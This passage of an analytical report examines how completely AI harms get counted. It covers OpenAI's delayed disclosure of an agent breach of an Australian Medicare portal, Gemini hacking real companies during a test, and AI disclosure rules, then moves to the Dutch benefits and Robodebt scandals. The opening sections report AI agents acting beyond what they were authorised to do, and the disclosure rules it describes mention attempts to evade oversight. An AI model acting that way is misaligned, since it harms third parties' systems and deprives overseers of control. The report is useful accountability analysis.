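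Investigations also take time. Smalley and Greig write that OpenAI delayed notifying Australia because it wanted to give the government a full account. A company that sends hundreds of unverified warnings could waste victims' time. Google says that Gemini stopped after identifying the systems as belonging to real companies, that the companies suffered no damage, and that Google made sure they knew. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google doesn't consider the behaviour misalignment.

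Most of the incidents also fell below the legal thresholds for reporting. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that none of the known breakouts clearly met the definition in California's law, or the very similar ones in the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027.

The argument about time is weaker for the Medicare breach. After 30 days OpenAI still did not have a full account, as its later statement about credentials shows. Services Australia could have started its own investigation in August with much less information than the email contained, and the weakness in its portal remained open in the meantime. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and has accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

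The argument from voluntary disclosure is also uncertain. OpenAI was the first to disclose only one of the four incidents in the first table, and it did so after the prime minister had criticised it. The German wiki and the United Nations activity also came to light through outsiders. By contrast, the six cases OpenAI volunteered took place mostly inside its own systems. This looks like the pattern in cyberattacks, where companies tended to volunteer the milder cases, but it could also arise if companies disclosed everything, since outsiders have almost no way to discover what happens inside a laboratory. Four incidents, chosen because their dates are well documented, are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

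Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6 that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with the country's government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This is some evidence against a similar breach by Anthropic's agents. Its strength depends on which transcripts the company searched and how many known breaches the search would have caught. An outside reviewer could test the search by planting examples of breaches in the transcripts.

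### Commitments and investigations as of December

OpenAI announced its disclosure deadlines on September 16. It will publish a case within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The disclosure framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and staff who want to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if others overrule them.

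OpenAI generally puts complex cases that involve third parties on a slower track, for which it has announced no fixed deadline. The Medicare breach would probably have gone on this track. If the 12-day limit had applied from the day OpenAI discovered the breach, the public would have known by August 27, two weeks before the government received its email. The new deadlines are therefore most likely to speed up reports of misbehaviour within OpenAI, and to help victims outside the company least.

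They could also create a false surge from September 2026 in any count by date of disclosure, because cases that would once have stayed private will start to become public. Counts by date of occurrence avoid this, although those figures will also keep changing as OpenAI searches its older records.

In Europe, the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that it remained unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. If the investigation establishes that companies must report such breaches, some incidents that now fall outside the rules would enter the official record, though not necessarily a public one.

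OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, committing to several layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The audits will reveal little about the number of incidents if auditors only check whether a company has the right procedures and don't sample its logs at random.

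Australia plans to go further by creating an AI safety regulator and requiring AI companies to report hacks, and it wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A duty to report hacks would have applied to the Medicare breach from August 11, when OpenAI discovered it. It would not have revealed the bushfire case any earlier unless it also required companies to search their logs, because OpenAI did not know about that access until the end of September.

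## Test on governments: the Dutch childcare benefits and Australian Robodebt cases

A government that runs a faulty system usually also holds the records that would show how many people the system harmed. The Dutch tax service wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay years of childcare benefit. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of welfare debts without lawful proof that people owed them. Both governments later published totals far above what outsiders had first found, so we can compare those totals with what complaints, appeals and other records would have shown.

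### Which parts used machine learning

In 2013, the Dutch benefits office began using a risk-classification model that learned from past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. Staff checked the applications with the highest risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model for using nationality as an input, which gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher scores.

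Other parts of the Dutch system followed fixed rules. The state secretary (junior minister) responsible for compensation told parliament that the office sent a letter asking for evidence if a childcare provider's annual statement was missing or differed significantly from the parent's application (Palmen, 2026). It sent about 193,000 of these letters a year between 2007 and 2018. Under the harshest rule, a parent who couldn't document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit.

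Robodebt used only fixed rules. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and counted the result as their income for every fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, the scheme would record A$1,000 of hidden income for each fortnight on benefits.

The AI Incident Database has one entry for each scandal, which is a complete count if an incident means a faulty system. Those two entries cover several hundred thousand incidents if each wrongful demand for money counts as one.

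### From 232 families to 43,753 parents

The Dutch national ombudsman gave the first official count in August 2017. Parents had complained after the office stopped their benefit during a fraud investigation into a childminding agency, and the ombudsman found that the office had treated 232 families too harshly. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws began to expose the wider problem in 2018.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
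|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 232 | Families in the ombudsman's report |
| November 2019 | About 300 | Parents from the same investigation whom an advisory committee wanted to compensate |
| 2020 | Several thousand | Victims the government expected when it decided on wider compensation |
| April 2021 | 31,325 | Parents who had asked for an assessment |
| December 2025 | 69,577 | Parents who had asked for an assessment |
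| December 2025 | 43,753 | Parents whom the government recognised as victims |

The last three figures come from the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), a progress report from the Dutch finance ministry. The 2020 expectation comes from NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

The final total of 43,753 is nearly 190 times the ombudsman's figure of 232. The ombudsman had examined one investigation and never tried to count victims nationally. The figure was a sound minimum, but no one could have inferred the final total from it.

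Lists of court rulings would have helped even less. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the rule that let the office reclaim a full year's benefit, so most parents who appealed against it lost. A researcher who counted only successful appeals would have missed those parents.

The compensation scheme also shows how many victims a quick check can find. Staff first assessed each parent's case briefly, and later did a fuller assessment that included the parent's own account. About 14,740 of the 43,753 recognised victims had failed the first check, so it found 66% of them. Another 5,286 parents dropped out after failing it. If the fuller assessment had recognised them at the same rate as the parents who continued, about 42%, the total would be about 2,200 higher. The true increase is probably smaller, since parents with weak cases had more reason to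 give up.

Objections added very few parents by comparison. The office recognised 92 parents who objected after the fuller assessment had turned them down, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to parliament. But thousands of objections were still open.

The number of victims also depends on who counts as a victim. The figure of 43,753 covers only parents, but on November 25, 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The figure also leaves out parents who never applied, perhaps because they had moved abroad or wanted nothing more to do with the tax service.

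### An official total can also be too high

Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, which gives people a strong reason to come forward. The scheme's rules also favoured parents. If a parent said the office had stopped the benefit without first writing to ask for evidence, staff generally accepted that account when they could find no letter.

Records of the letters did exist. State auditors examined them, and the Ministerie van Financiën accepted in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that they were accurate and complete. According to NL Times, sources told the newspaper *NRC* that at least 20,000 compensated parents weren't victims. If the sources are right, at most 23,753 of the recognised victims were actually victims.

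Palmen disputes the claim. The records show that the office sent a standard letter, but they don't include every reply. A missing letter was also only one of the circumstances that could show bias, so a parent might still qualify for other reasons. She has refused to reassess everyone because it would be impractical and cause great distress.

A random sample would cause much less. Independent reviewers could reassess 400 recognised parents, without changing anyone's compensation, and estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about five percentage points, or 2,200 people. The auditors looked up the letters for 130 parents, but the ministry had not asked them to judge whether those parents were victims.

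### How much harm came from the risk model?

Nobody can say how many of the 43,753 recognised parents were victims of the machine-learning model, because the office did not systematically record, for each benefit year, which circumstances had led it to recognise a parent. Palmen could say only that about 34,000 parents qualified in at least one year because of "institutional bias". That category covers how officials treated people, whether or not the model had selected them.

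Some of the harm clearly had causes other than the model. The model can't have caused any before 2013, and the ombudsman's 232 families came from the investigation of the childminding agency.

Even with full records, the share of harm attributed to the model rather than the rules would depend on the comparison. Suppose that staff checked the 10,000 applications with the highest scores and wrongly took benefits from 2,000 families, and that checking 10,000 random applications under the same rules would have wronged 1,200. In this invented example, the model added 800 cases and the harsh rules explain the other 1,200. Under fairer rules, either way of choosing applications might have wronged almost no families. The model could also have shifted harm towards families without Dutch nationality even if the total had stayed the same.

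Researchers could estimate the model's effect by comparing applications just above the score that triggered a check with those just below it. The families in the two groups should be very similar, so any large difference in wrongful repayment demands would come from being selected for a check. This comparison requires the original scores, the cut-offs and the final outcomes, all of which belong to the state.

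### When the state controls the records

Sandra Palmen, the state secretary who now has to defend the total, was a lawyer at the benefits office in 2017. In March of that year she wrote a memo saying that the office had acted wrongly towards the first group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

A larger gap in the records became public in 2026. The tax service had set up a closed "data vault" in 2019 for old files that it had failed to delete or archive on time. It did not search the vault when a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy later demanded documents. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Datakluis* (2026), a letter to parliament, the accounting firm BDO found that staff had asked more than once whether the search should include the vault, but it found no record of an answer. A senior official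 at the benefits office received an email about the vault on July 17, 2025. The government told parliament nine months later, on April 15, 2026.

Whether anyone deliberately hid the files from the inquiry is still disputed. Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026) reported that the state secretary for finance, Eelco Eerenberg, declined in September 2026 to file a criminal complaint against officials while this remained unproven. There is stronger evidence that officials later stayed silent on purpose. According to Joop's *En maar blijven liegen*, documents obtained by RTL Nieuws indicate that officials decided in September 2025 not to mention the vault to the inspectorate that oversees government records. The inspectorate learned of it in April 2026.

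Nobody outside the tax service could have accounted for these files, because even their number was uncertain. BDO estimated that there were about 64 million, but the ministry found about 25 million when it began to make them searchable. A random sample from the tax service's other systems would not have given an upper limit on the number of relevant documents in the vault. Interviewees also told BDO that staff had deleted some files after a request.

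The files in the vault may not change the number of victims much. Eerenberg (2026) told parliament that they would not affect earlier decisions to recognise parents. But they could still help people whom the government rejected, or show how officials chose whom to investigate. De Kruif, in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*, reports that an internal memo from September 2025 warned that victims were also not receiving all the documents relevant to them. State Secretary Palmen's ministry said the memo had never reached her.

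### Robodebt: legal warnings and unpublished defeats

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that Australian government lawyers had advised officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year left out this advice. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, reached a similar conclusion in a draft that the department never asked it to finalise. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after the solicitor-general, its chief legal adviser on such questions, had also found it unlawful.

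Tribunal rulings could have alerted the public much sooner. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its first-level decisions. An appeal would have led to a public ruling at the next level, but the department instead cancelled those debts and kept using the same method on everyone else.

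The first public test case, which Madeleine Masterton brought in February 2019, ended in a similar way when the government reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule. In November 2019 the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid.

The full scale then emerged from the government's own files. In May 2020 the government promised to refund 470,000 debts. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money, even though the method used to identify their debts was unlawful, so there were fewer false debts than unlawful ones.

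The Australian total was much easier to find than the Dutch one because Robodebt used a fixed rule. Officials could search their database for every debt that relied on averaging, whereas the harm to each Dutch family depended on several officials' decisions. A simple system can still cause hidden harm on a huge scale, but a willing government can count it.

### Could complaints and tribunal rulings have revealed the total?

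Suppose a researcher in 2018 had obtained two confidential lists, one of 5,000 people who had complained to the ombudsman about an averaged debt and one of 1,000 who had won at the tribunal, with 200 people on both. (These numbers are invented.) The two-list formula would give 5,000 × 1,000 / 200 = 25,000, far below the court's later figure of 433,000.

One reason for such a gap is that the lists aren't independent. Someone with the time and confidence to complain is also more likely to appeal, and a community lawyer may suggest doing both. The larger problem is that people who paid without protest had no chance of appearing on either list, so they are unlistable. If 25,000 were the correct number of people willing to challenge a debt, the other 408,000, or 94%, would be unlistable.

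The court's figures don't show exactly how many people paid without complaining. About 88% of those with an unlawful debt paid at least part of it, but some had complained first, and the government took money from others by withholding their tax refunds. Many may have assumed the government's calculation was right. A wrong debt letter looks much like a correct one, and few people keep payslips from years earlier.

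A survey of randomly chosen welfare recipients would have worked better than either list. If researchers had recalculated 400 random debts from payslips and bank statements, they would have found both people who paid without complaining and people who complained. The department held the names needed to draw that sample, so an outside body such as the ombudsman would have needed the power to demand them. That body would also have needed a way to check that the department had supplied every name, because the Royal Commission found that officials had misled the ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme.

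### The 2,030 deaths after debt notices

In early 2019 Australia's Department of Human Services told the Senate that 2,030 people had died after receiving a Robodebt notice between July 2016 and October 2018. Of these, 429 were under 35, and the department had marked 663 as vulnerable, for example because of mental illness. Many people have since quoted 2,030 as the scheme's death toll.

The figure includes deaths from every cause, so it shows neither an excess nor the absence of one. The calculation would be:

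excess = 2,030 − sum over all groups of (years lived after the notice × usual death rate)

If 900,000 people received notices at an even rate over the 28 months, the count would cover an average of 14 months per person, or 1.05 million person-years in total. The table, whose figures are all invented, divides those person-years among three age groups.

| Age | Years lived after a notice | Usual deaths per 1,000 a year | Expected deaths |
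|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 500,000 | 0.6 | 300 |
| 35–54 | 400,000 | 1.7 | 680 |
| 55 and over | 150,000 | 6.0 | 900 |
| Total | 1,050,000 | | 1,880 |

The excess would then be 150 deaths, more than chance would easily explain. But this estimate depends heavily on how healthy the recipients were. Many people on welfare are in poor health. If the recipients' usual death rate were 30% higher than in the table, 2,444 deaths would be expected, 414 more than were observed. But the scheme targeted people with recent earnings, who may be healthier than most welfare recipients. If their usual death rate were 20% lower than in the table, the excess would be 526.

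To solve this, a researcher has to compare the death rate of people who received notices with that of other people, such as welfare recipients of the same age, health and work history who received their notices later or not at all. Comparing the same people before and after their notice can't work, because everyone who received one was alive on the day it was sent, so their death rate before then is zero.

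The study would need the date of each notice, the size of the debt, the person's age, sex, benefit type and medical history, and the date and cause of any death. The Australian Bureau of Statistics already links welfare, tax and death records for research, so the main thing missing would be the department's list of notices. Researchers should count suicides separately. At a rate of 12 per 100,000 people a year, 126 suicides would normally be expected over 1.05 million person-years, and an increase of about 22 would be more than chance would usually produce. But a group with twice the usual suicide rate would have 252 even if the scheme had no effect.

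Individual deaths can still provide strong evidence, even if the total number of deaths shows no visible excess. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

### Secret military and police systems

The Dutch parents knew they had lost their benefit, and Robodebt's victims received a letter. But people whom secret software puts on a police watchlist or selects as military targets may never learn that software was involved. When they don't, complaints and lawsuits record almost none of the harm, and secrecy laws can keep the remaining cases out of published judgments.

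Records from outside the state can still show how many people were injured or died. In Kosovo, interviews and exhumations were used to estimate the number of killings without relying on the forces responsible. Lists of the dead compiled in similar ways could give a minimum number of civilian deaths in a war where an army uses AI to choose targets, but they could not show which deaths the AI contributed to, because that information is in the army's logs. Estimates of excess deaths may also be weaker in wartime, because the death register may be incomplete or controlled by one side.

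Police systems leave more traces when they lead to an arrest. A judge could require prosecutors to tell the defence whenever software helped identify a suspect, which would create a record outside the police force. The record would omit people whom officers stopped, searched or watched but never charged.

Inspectors with security clearance could set an upper limit by drawing a random sample of the system's decisions, and could publish that limit without revealing any operation. As the Dutch data vault shows, they would also need the power to search for undisclosed archives, and a law against deleting the logs before the inspection.
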